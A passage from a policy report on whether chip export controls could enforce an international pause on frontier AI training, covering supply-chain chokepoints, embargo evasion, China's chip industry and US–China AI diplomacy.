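Denial was least effective when the target could buy from another supplier. American satellite rules had little effect on China while Europe was selling to it, whereas India had few other sources for a cryogenic engine. Takshashila Institution's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), which draws on a wider set of cases, similarly finds that denial works only when several countries jointly control the supply, the target cannot easily adapt and no alternative partner is available.

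### Why successes are easier to find

The historical record can overstate how often denial creates independent industries, because successes are better remembered than failures. People remember India's engine because it eventually flew, but few outside the history of computing remember the Ural-10. Suppose denial leads 20 countries to start their own programmes and five succeed. If historians write about all five successes but only three of the 15 failures, the success rate among the recorded programmes will be 63 per cent, when the true rate was 25 per cent.

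Governments also tend to deny technology to countries that already want it badly and have the engineers to use it. Many of those countries would have built their own industry anyway. According to Thakur (2014), India began planning a rocket with its own cryogenic stage in 1990, two years before the American sanctions. China's campaign to replace foreign chipmaking tools also began long before the recent American controls (CSIS, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*).

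An open market can also kill a local industry before it becomes competitive. Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray* reports that when Cray returned to India in the 1990s, the head of C-DAC accused the United States of wanting to stop a supercomputer industry from developing there. C-DAC had an interest in saying so, but cheap foreign machines would have given Indian buyers less reason to choose its PARAM. This supports the critics of denial, because it suggests that sales can keep a country dependent.

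### A study with a comparison group

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by studying about 10,000 Chinese firms instead of a few famous projects. In 2006 the US government proposed restricting exports to China of 77 types of product with both civilian and military uses. It dropped 18 of them after a review and restricted the other 59 from 2007. Liu and colleagues compared firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the ones the government dropped.

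The restrictions reduced trade. Relative to the comparison group, the affected firms' imports of the restricted products fell by 89.5 per cent from the United States and by 55.4 per cent overall, so other countries did not make up for the lost American supplies. But the same firms increased their research spending by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. Among Chinese suppliers of the restricted products, applications for related patents rose by 361 per cent, though from a low base of about two a year per 100 firms to about nine.

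This is good evidence that denial makes firms try harder to innovate, but weaker evidence that they catch up. The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4 per cent, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting improvements in technology. A patent can also cover something useful that is still years behind the best foreign product.

The comparison has weaknesses too. American officials considered each product's military use, American exports and whether China could buy it elsewhere when choosing the 18 to drop, so the choice was not random. When Liu and colleagues matched the firms more closely, the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant, though the increases in patenting remained significant. Their records of who supplied whom begin only in 2014, so they would omit suppliers that had tried to replace American products and gone out of business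 by then.

### Whether denial would help a pause

In these cases, denial usually delayed a capability without preventing it. A delay could be enough for a short pause. Suppose a country could train a frontier model in three years with imported chips, or in ten years if it had to develop its own. A coalition that refused to sell it chips would keep it from breaking a five-year pause. In a 15-year pause, the country could train a frontier model from year ten, and the coalition could no longer stop it by cutting off supplies. If the coalition sold it chips, the country could break the pause after three years, but it would still depend on the coalition for replacements and might accept inspectors in return.

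Denying technology to other states would keep them behind for less time during a pause than during a race, because the leaders would no longer be advancing. The National Academies panel thought the Soviet Union would remain behind "as long as the West continues its own pace of innovation".

What is denied could affect the delay more than how many countries are denied it. The United States refused India a finished supercomputer, and India built one from processors it could still buy. The National Academies report recommended controlling the equipment for making computer parts for as long as it lasted, even as controls on computers expired. Such equipment stays useful longer than computers do, and a country without it has trouble setting up its own production. According to the report, large machines that came from few suppliers and relied on those suppliers for maintenance were also much easier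 to control than goods sold by the million.

A new producer can later join the coalition. The Missile Technology Control Regime, whose rules the United States had cited against India's engine deal, admitted India in June 2016. India had already mastered the engine by then, but it agreed to control its own missile-related exports. A country that has built its own chip industry might likewise join a pause, though it could ask for more in return because the coalition could no longer threaten its chip supply.

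A country that stayed outside the coalition could sell chips to others as well as use them. The coalition would then have helped create the kind of alternative supplier that weakened American satellite controls. Denial could reduce the number of frontier-capable states for several years, but the number could then rise faster because every country the coalition refused could buy elsewhere.

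## Using the chip supply chain to enforce a pause

Past embargoes worked best when a few suppliers controlled a technology and the target had no quick substitute. The most advanced AI chips fit that description unusually well. Nearly all of them depend on companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. A coalition that included those five countries could stop most others from getting enough compute to break a pause.

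### Who controls each step

American companies, usually Nvidia, design most AI chips. TSMC then makes the processors in Taiwan by printing the designs onto silicon discs called wafers. It prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Finally, TSMC joins the processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging.

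| Step | Main companies | Governments best placed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, whose chips used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025 | United States |
| Making advanced processors | TSMC, about 90% | Taiwan |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | South Korea and the United States together |
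| Advanced packaging | TSMC, nearly all for leading AI chips | Taiwan |

The design and processor figures are Epoch AI's estimates. The memory figures are shares of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (박, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, 2026) and add up to 101 because of rounding. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking was lower, at a record 72.5 per cent (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026), because that market includes older and simpler chips. Samsung had 5.9 per cent of that market and China's SMIC had 5.4 per cent (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, 2026).

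The leading supplier of a component can change without changing which governments control the supply. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 64 to 50 per cent in a year, and that the research firm Bernstein estimates Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter. But both companies are Korean, and their combined share rose from 79 to 83 per cent over the same year.

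The United States can also block foreign companies' sales. In December 2024 alone, Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks, worth $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). New American export controls then effectively closed the Chinese market. Those shipments suggest how much a buyer could stockpile with a month's warning.

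High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging are probably the best production steps to restrict, because AI uses nearly all of the supply. By contrast, the four American designers of AI chips used only about 12 per cent of advanced processor production in 2025, and much of the rest went into phones and computers. All three HBM makers have effectively sold out, so they could refuse a holdout and sell the same memory to someone else. But if a pause reduced demand for AI chips, refusing customers would cost the makers more.

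### How to cut off a holdout

The coalition would have to deny holdouts components as well as finished chips, since a holdout could design its own processor and pay TSMC to make it. It would also have to deny them chipmaking machines. ASML has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). But chipmakers can produce fairly advanced processors with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines by printing each layer in several passes. FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group, says Chinese firms bought hundreds of these machines because Dutch and Japanese export rules were looser than American ones.

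Lithography machines need constant servicing by their makers' engineers, which gives the coalition some control over machines it has already sold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), a bill still before Congress, would stop American and allied companies from repairing equipment in China's advanced chip factories, updating its software or giving advice remotely. FDD Action, which supports the bill, argues that it could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. Both predictions could be right, though each comes from a party with an interest in the outcome.

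Chips that a holdout already has are harder to control. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may add to the annual defence bill, would require a way to check where exported chips are. In the strictest version, a chip would have to signal its location. One way to do this is to time the chip's replies to a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply arrives within ten milliseconds of the server's request, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

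The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, a member, privately told Congressman Bill Foster that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that officials could settle for "periodic" inspections instead, and that owners who knew the dates could move chips beforehand.

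Tracking a chip does not stop anyone from using it. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) list several devices that might prevent use, including "offline licensing", in which a chip works only while its owner has a valid licence. A coalition could disable chips in a holdout state by refusing to renew their licences. But Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of this hardware is not ready to use, and it would not affect older chips that lack it.

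Remote access to chips is the quickest thing to cut off, because a data centre's owner can close the customer's account. Earlier American rules generally let Chinese companies rent chips abroad. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) explains that on 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to block Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely. A holdout might still rent chips through a company registered elsewhere, so data centres would have to find out who their customers really were.

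### How fast a holdout's compute would shrink

Suppose a coalition cuts off new chips to a state that already has compute equal to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about half as much as xAI used to train Grok 4. Each year 10 per cent of the state's working chips fail, rising to 20 per cent after the third year as they age. These rates are assumptions. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which has proposed an international halt to superintelligence, expects holdouts' stocks to shrink as chips break down and become obsolete, but doesn't estimate how fast.

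Suppose the state's compute would have doubled every year if sales had continued. That is slower than the recent 3.3-fold annual growth in world compute, but close to the growth in TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. According to Epoch AI, TSMC could package 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later.

The last two columns of the table adjust the number of surviving chips for better training methods, which let the same chips produce a more capable model. All figures are in thousands of H100-equivalents.

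| Years after the cut-off | Compute if sales had continued | Chips still working | Adjusted for methods that improve 20% a year | Adjusted for methods that improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 90 | 108 | 270 |
| 2 | 400 | 81 | 117 | 729 |
| 3 | 800 | 73 | 126 | 1,968 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 58 | 121 | 4,724 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 47 | 116 | 11,337 |

After five years of the embargo, the state has 47,000 working chips, over 98 per cent fewer than the 3.2 million it would have had if sales had continued. But a pause has to keep it from training a model beyond a fixed limit. If training such a model initially takes as much compute as Grok 4's 200,000 chips provided, the state can never exceed the limit when training methods improve by 20 per cent a year. It can exceed the limit in the third year if they improve by 50 per cent a year, and within one year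 if they improve threefold a year.

According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), training methods have historically improved threefold each year. With a tenth of the chips failing each year, hardware losses outweigh the gains from better methods only if methods improve by less than about 11 per cent a year. Scher and colleagues therefore want a pause to restrict research on training methods as well as chips.

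Progress might slow during a pause because the leading labs would no longer be training ever larger models, but a single discovery could still greatly reduce the compute needed for training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress.

A state with fewer chips can also run them for longer. If a training run took 200,000 chips 100 days, the 47,000 chips left after five years could finish it in about 14 months, provided they kept working and could run the model efficiently. The longer run would at least give other governments more time to notice and respond. In Gan's model, limits on a follower's hardware gave the leader only an extra month or two.

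### Ways round the embargo

**Existing stocks.** Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so even a small share of the world's stock matters. Plan A estimates that inspectors would miss 1.5 per cent of the world's chips. On Stanford HAI's count, that is about 257,000 H100-equivalents, more than xAI used for Grok 4. These chips would probably have several owners, so a single government might not be able to use them all. Scher and colleagues suggest that measuring electricity use could help inspectors find them.

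**Smuggling.** Epoch AI estimates that China had 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, more than six times the holdout's stock in the example. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with illegally sending China $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Scher and colleagues' figures imply a 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, so $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 chips. Smuggling might fall sharply if China joined a pause, since China seems to be the largest customer, but smaller holdouts could still use the same dealers and routes.

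A state could divide 100,000 chips among 11 sites to keep each site below the detectable size in *How to Catch a GPU*, though training would be slower because the chips would have to exchange data over long distances. Scher and colleagues propose that members ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored data centres. Under that ban, a member would need 6,250 sites to hide the same number of chips. A holdout has not accepted this limit and would need to hide its chips only if it feared sabotage or an attack.

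If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 15 after eight years, which is within Scher and colleagues' 16-chip limit. They warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too, and doubt that anyone could monitor those.

A holdout might also buy from China if China stayed outside the pause and made enough chips to export.

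### Getting every supplier to agree

A single supplier can stop production for a while by refusing to sell, because a chip needs every component. For example, TSMC's processors would be of little use to a holdout that couldn't get high-bandwidth memory. But the holdout could develop a substitute sooner if other suppliers sold it machines and parts. A lasting embargo therefore needs all the main supplier governments to take part, and each has a reason to keep selling while the others refuse.

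Everyone would benefit from a successful pause, but the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML would lose sales to China. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the MATCH Act already puts up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Other members of a pause agreement could compensate ASML. The $9 billion is only about a sixth of the $52 billion that the four American chip designers spent on components in 2025.

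Taiwan and South Korea might lose more, though mainly if the pause itself reduced demand. According to Epoch AI, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are the three most valuable companies in Asia, excluding state-owned firms. The companies could keep selling chips for running existing models, but their governments would want to know how much business would remain.

The United States is considering coercing its allies into matching its chip controls. The MATCH Act would give them 150 days to do so, with one possible extension of 90 days, before the United States imposed its own controls on their equipment. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that all this equipment relies on some American technology, so if a company disobeyed, Washington could cut it off from that technology, fine it or seize its assets.

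Dutch officials oppose this. The foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners", and Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in early December, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). They object mainly to another country setting their export rules. The Netherlands itself restricted some DUV machines in 2023, so it might accept stricter controls under a treaty it helped write. Coercion could also become less effective during a long pause, because foreign companies would have a strong reason to replace American parts.

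A pause could need at least six governments even while only two can build frontier AI. The United States and China would need to stop training, and Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan would need to help keep others from starting. If China stayed out of the pause, it could retaliate against an embargo by withholding the rare earths that chipmakers need.

### Why the United States and China would still need inspections

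An embargo can keep other countries from catching up, but it would do little to stop a country that already has millions of chips. The United States has roughly 12 million H100-equivalents of compute. If every foreign supplier cut it off and its chips failed at the rates in the example, that stock would take about 20 years to shrink to the size of the Grok 4 cluster. China's stock would take about 11 years, even if China made no more chips.

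Scher and colleagues propose export controls mainly for countries outside the agreement. The United States and China would inspect each other's chips and use their own intelligence services to look for secret projects. If either country broke the pause, a supplier could still punish it by withholding new chips, but couldn't prevent a training run on chips the country already had.

Current export controls also mainly target China, which a pause would need as a member. If the United States lifted the controls to win China's agreement, China could build up compute that would let it break out of the pause faster. If the United States kept them, it would be asking China to help enforce an embargo on others while still under one itself.

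## China's domestic AI chip industry since the 2022 export controls

In 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. China now has companies working on every major step of the chip supply chain, but they are all behind the foreign leaders, and most still depend on foreign machines or parts. Foreign suppliers can hold China back only while it needs them, so the timing of a pause depends partly on how long this dependence lasts.

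The table compares China with the foreign leader at each step, using estimates from Epoch AI, the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

| Step | China | Foreign leader | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor density, in transistors per square millimetre | SMIC: 113 million | TSMC, for Nvidia's newest chips: 224 million | Epoch AI, 2026 |
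| Peak speed of an AI chip, in trillions of low-precision operations a second | Huawei Ascend 950: 2,000 | Nvidia B300: 13,500 | Epoch AI, 2026 |
| Usable high-bandwidth memory | Chinese-made supply for Huawei: 1 unit | Nvidia's supply: 73 units | Epoch AI, 2026 |
| Immersion DUV machines a year | About 5 | ASML: about 130 | Tom's Hardware, August 2026 |
| Power of EUV light source | About 100 watts, in a laboratory | ASML: about 600 watts, in factories | Tom's Hardware, August 2026 |

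### SMIC's processors

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has no EUV machines, so it prints its finest circuits in several passes with older DUV machines. In June 2026 SemiAnalysis published its examination of a Huawei phone chip made with SMIC's newest process, N+3. According to Tom's Hardware, the chip has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million in chips made with TSMC's older N6 process. But the extra passes make SMIC's process more expensive and less mature. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's until 2030.

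Reliable figures for SMIC's yield, the share of its chips that work, are hard to find. *China AI Chips*, a blog post by the consultancy ChoZan, gives a yield of 20 to 40 per cent for SMIC's 7-nanometre chips, compared with an industry norm above 80, but doesn't specify which chips. Yield depends heavily on size because a bigger chip is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, a process that yields 70 per cent on a small phone chip would yield only 12 per cent on an 800-square-millimetre chip.

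Huawei has apparently responded to this problem by using smaller pieces of silicon. Its 2025 AI chip used two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, and the Ascend 950 uses two of about 400. With the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, that change would raise the yield of each piece from 18 to 35 per cent. Production is also slow. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* cites a JP Morgan estimate that a finished Ascend takes about eight months to make, compared with three for a similar TSMC chip.

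Analysts disagree about whether SMIC can make enough processors. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's capacity the immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and estimated that Huawei needed at most 20,000 to make millions of Ascend dies. Epoch AI thinks memory will run short first.

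### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's Ascend 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 best suited to training, was due in the last quarter of 2026. It does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

Huawei has since moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters to the first quarter of 2027, according to the Russian publication Открытые системы (*В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов*, 2026). Huawei says the chip is about twice as good as its predecessor. If so, Nvidia's Rubin chips would be about nine times as fast as the Ascend 960, rather than the 17.5 times Epoch AI had projected for 2027.

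Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its newest system links up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's. These counts overstate Huawei's advantage, because any two chips in Nvidia's system can exchange data at full speed, while distant chips in Huawei's share connections that may be congested. Huawei's software is also much less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

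### Memory

China's main memory maker, CXMT, has only recently begun producing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in quantity, and Chinese HBM is two generations behind the best. Huawei has instead relied on a stockpile of foreign HBM. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of it in the last months of 2024, before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips this year.

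| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference that needs the least memory bandwidth. That leaves the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM as the best measure of what China can make for training without foreign memory. They are equivalent to about 120,000 H100s.

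China's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should improve quickly. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. Nvidia would then have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei, instead of 73 times.

### Lithography machines

China has started making immersion DUV machines, which focus their light through a thin layer of water. A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, plans to make about five this year and 20 in 2027. Chipmakers will use the first ones for testing. Nobody has published how fast or accurate the machines are, and many critical parts come from Japan, whose government could block their export.

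EUV is much further away. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen, partly from salvaged ASML components. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip.

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light source that it said was 90 per cent Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that it produced 15 watts. A specialist quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless.

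### Total compute, and what Chinese labs train on

Huawei's 1.5 million chips provide as much compute as about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million provide as much as about 23 million. Huawei will therefore produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of China's domestic AI compute production, which would put the Chinese total at roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of Nvidia's output.

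With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei might produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1 per cent of what Nvidia would make by then. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 million to 18 million in 2030. Epoch AI calls this calculation rough, and it assumes specifications for a chip that Huawei has not yet described.

No published figure seems to exist for the share of Chinese frontier training that runs on foreign chips, so sales are the nearest substitute. The research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia supplied 55 per cent of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025 and Chinese firms 41 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Huawei believes it now outsells Nvidia in China (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)).

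Foreign chips probably account for a larger share of AI training in China than of chip sales there. Many Ascend chips are designed to run models rather than train them, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can get it. DeepSeek's experience also suggests that switching to domestic chips is hardest for large training runs. China probably still does most of its frontier training on foreign chips, though that share may fall quickly now that the United States has moved to stop Chinese firms from renting advanced American chips abroad.

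### Did the controls speed China up?

Some people argue that the controls helped Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. Nvidia says it had 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and that its profit nearly tripled from a year earlier. The article describes Chinese AI demand as a captive market for SMIC.

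Chinese makers of chipmaking tools have gained too. Chinese factories bought 35 per cent of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from about 10 per cent in 2022. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) describes how the memory maker YMTC, which bought about half its equipment from American firms until the United States restricted it in 2022, is moving to factories with mostly Chinese tools. Similarly, Chinese firms affected by the smaller American restrictions of 2007 applied for more patents afterwards.

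Others reply that China wanted independence in chipmaking long before 2022. Low, Turner and Dean point out in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026) that the lithography company SMEE dates from 2002 and that the state began another push in 2008. In 2019 China also launched a drive to recruit chip experts working abroad, offering signing bonuses of at least $420,000, according to Reuters.

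The recruitment drive began in 2019, before the 2022 controls, but it may have been a response to earlier American measures. The United States had begun pressing the Netherlands to withhold EUV machines in 2018, and it blacklisted Huawei in 2019. SMEE's history is better evidence that China's ambition didn't depend on American restrictions, although the company achieved little during its first two decades.

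There is also good evidence that the controls still slow China down. Three people familiar with the EUV project told Reuters that export restrictions had delayed China's self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's production. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained Korean memory and processors made by TSMC, some of which Huawei had obtained through a shell company. Huawei is unlikely to have done this if Chinese suppliers could have met its needs.

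Much of the guaranteed demand comes from the Chinese government. Since the end of 2025, it has required new chip factories to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers, and it pushes data centres to use Chinese chips. In *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Ma (2026) quotes industry observers who call the move to domestic chips irreversible whether American controls tighten or relax. The Global Times has a reason to discourage controls, but if the observers are right, lifting the controls would not make China dependent on foreign chips again.

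The two sides often measure different things. Market share shows how far Chinese firms have replaced foreign ones at home, while total compute shows how far China is behind. Both sides could be right if the controls made China more independent but also left it with fewer chips. Chinese suppliers' share of domestic tool sales supports this reading. It has passed 40 per cent for etching and deposition tools but is only 18 per cent for lithography tools, mostly older ones, where the technology is hardest to copy and demand has helped least.

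### When China could supply itself

Forecasts differ partly because they describe different milestones. The earliest comes from Bernstein, a research firm, which expects China to be able to make more AI chips than it demands by 2028, according to the trade publication Forkast. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch Nvidia by 2030. Both forecasts could be right, since Chinese buyers might want far fewer chips than Nvidia sells worldwide.

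Making the machines will take longer. Low and colleagues base their forecast on how long ASML and its customers took to get from early tools to mass production.

| Milestone | Forecast | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip capacity exceeds Chinese demand | 2028 | Bernstein, in Forkast, 2026 |
| High-volume production of Chinese immersion DUV machines | 2028–31 | UBS, in TrendForce, September 2026 |
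| Large-scale production of 7-nanometre chips with those machines | About 2035 | Low and colleagues, June 2026 |
| First working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 (official target) or 2030 (insiders) | Reuters, December 2025 |
| Large-scale chip production with Chinese EUV machines | 2037–39 | Low and colleagues, June 2026 |

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and chipmakers sold the first chips made with its EUV machines in 2019. If China took the same 18 years from its 2025 prototype, it would reach that point in 2043. Low and colleagues use a shorter gap of 12 to 14 years. China could be faster still, because it knows which approach worked, can hire people who built the original and may get increasing help from AI. But its suppliers of mirrors, lasers and chemicals are much less experienced than ASML's were.

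Previous forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In March 2025, Chinese media reported that Huawei would test EUV production that year and use it for mass production in 2026, but nobody confirmed the reports. SMEE announced a 28-nanometre machine in 2023, but no factory has used it.

Forecasts of Huawei's output were too low. An earlier Epoch AI article reported a target of 400,000 Ascend chips for 2025, and Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had used 800,000 as a deliberately generous assumption. Its forecast that Huawei would produce about 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 still looks accurate, because Nvidia also grew and makes much more powerful chips. Much of Huawei's unexpected output in 2025 depended on foreign components, so it is weaker evidence of China's independence than the number of chips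 suggests.

### How long denial could hold China back

Denying China more chips would not keep its labs from reaching today's frontier, because they are only some months behind with the chips they already have. If China has 14 per cent as much AI compute as the United States, its stock equals about 1.7 million H100s. If 10 per cent of that stock fails each year, the rate assumed earlier for a holdout, China would need the equivalent of 170,000 new H100s a year to replace its losses. Huawei should exceed that in 2027 using only Chinese memory, and should reach about 1 million in 2028. An embargo on chips and memory would then no longer shrink China's stock, though it would still slow its growth.

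Denying China chips could still limit how far it went beyond the frontier if it stayed outside the pause. A model that needed 10 million H100-equivalents would probably be out of China's reach until about 2030, even in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario. That assumes training methods do not improve. If they became three times as efficient each year, China's existing 1.7 million H100-equivalents could do the work of 15 million after two years.

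Foreign suppliers have a stronger hold over China's factories. ASML machines print all the advanced chips that China makes, so a coalition that withheld servicing and spare parts might cut production as well as slow its growth. Chinese factories already use outside engineers and grey-market parts to keep older machines running, which would lessen the effect. This hold could weaken from about 2028 if UBS is right about Chinese DUV machines, or last until the mid-2030s if Low and colleagues are right.

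A coalition would therefore have perhaps two to nine years to use denial against China, which could already train frontier models. Once China could make and maintain its own DUV machines, suppliers could no longer stop it from producing 7-nanometre chips, and a few million of those might be enough to break a pause. The coalition would then need China's agreement unless it was prepared to use broader sanctions or force.

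China might also sell chips to other holdouts from a pause. Huawei is exploring markets including Malaysia and Egypt (The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026). For now it has few chips to spare, and it admitted in September that it could not meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). Matching the cluster that trained Grok 4 would take about 400,000 of its 950DT chips, more than Huawei will make this year. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, that much compute would be less than 2 per cent of Huawei's annual output.

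## Whether China would join a pause

An embargo might hold back China's chip factories for another two to nine years. But China can already train frontier models, so it will stop only if its government agrees to.

No decision matters more to a pause than China's, except the American government's. Chinese labs are some months behind American ones, and in Gan's model a leader that pauses alone has about a year before the follower overtakes it. A pause without China would therefore last about as long as the American lead. If China joined, the pause would cover both states that can now train near the frontier and, on Epoch AI's October estimate, about 82 per cent of the world's AI compute.

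### China's proposals and domestic rules

The Chinese government has called for international rules on AI for years, but not for a limit on training. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 said that AI should always remain under human control. It also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, which sounds like a complaint about American chip controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, partly to help poorer countries get the technology. These positions are consistent with wanting a pause, but also with wanting more chips and influence.

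Since August 2023, China has generally required companies to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The rules exempt models that are not offered to the public, so they would not stop a lab from training the largest model its chips can handle. But enforcing them has given officials practice in vetting models, which would be useful if Beijing decided to enforce a pause.

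Some leading Chinese scientists want firmer limits. In March 2024, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and former Baidu president Ya-Qin Zhang signed a statement in Beijing with Yoshua Bengio and other Western researchers. It said that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Chinese officials tend to present safety as a way to continue developing AI. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver cannot step on the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work.

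In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on governments to pace frontier AI, and the US and Chinese governments both reacted badly. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump called fears of an AI disaster a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to keep America ahead. Both governments softened their tone before Xi's visit to Washington later that month, when he said the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI".

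### What the two governments wrote down

The White House and Xinhua published separate lists of results from Xi's visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Most of what they reportedly agreed about AI there comes from remarks by American officials.

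| Subject | American account | Chinese account | In writing from both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks (September) | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to meet next "by November 2026" | An "AI Dialogue", to meet next "in November 2026" | Yes |
| Emergency contact (September) | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" | Yes |
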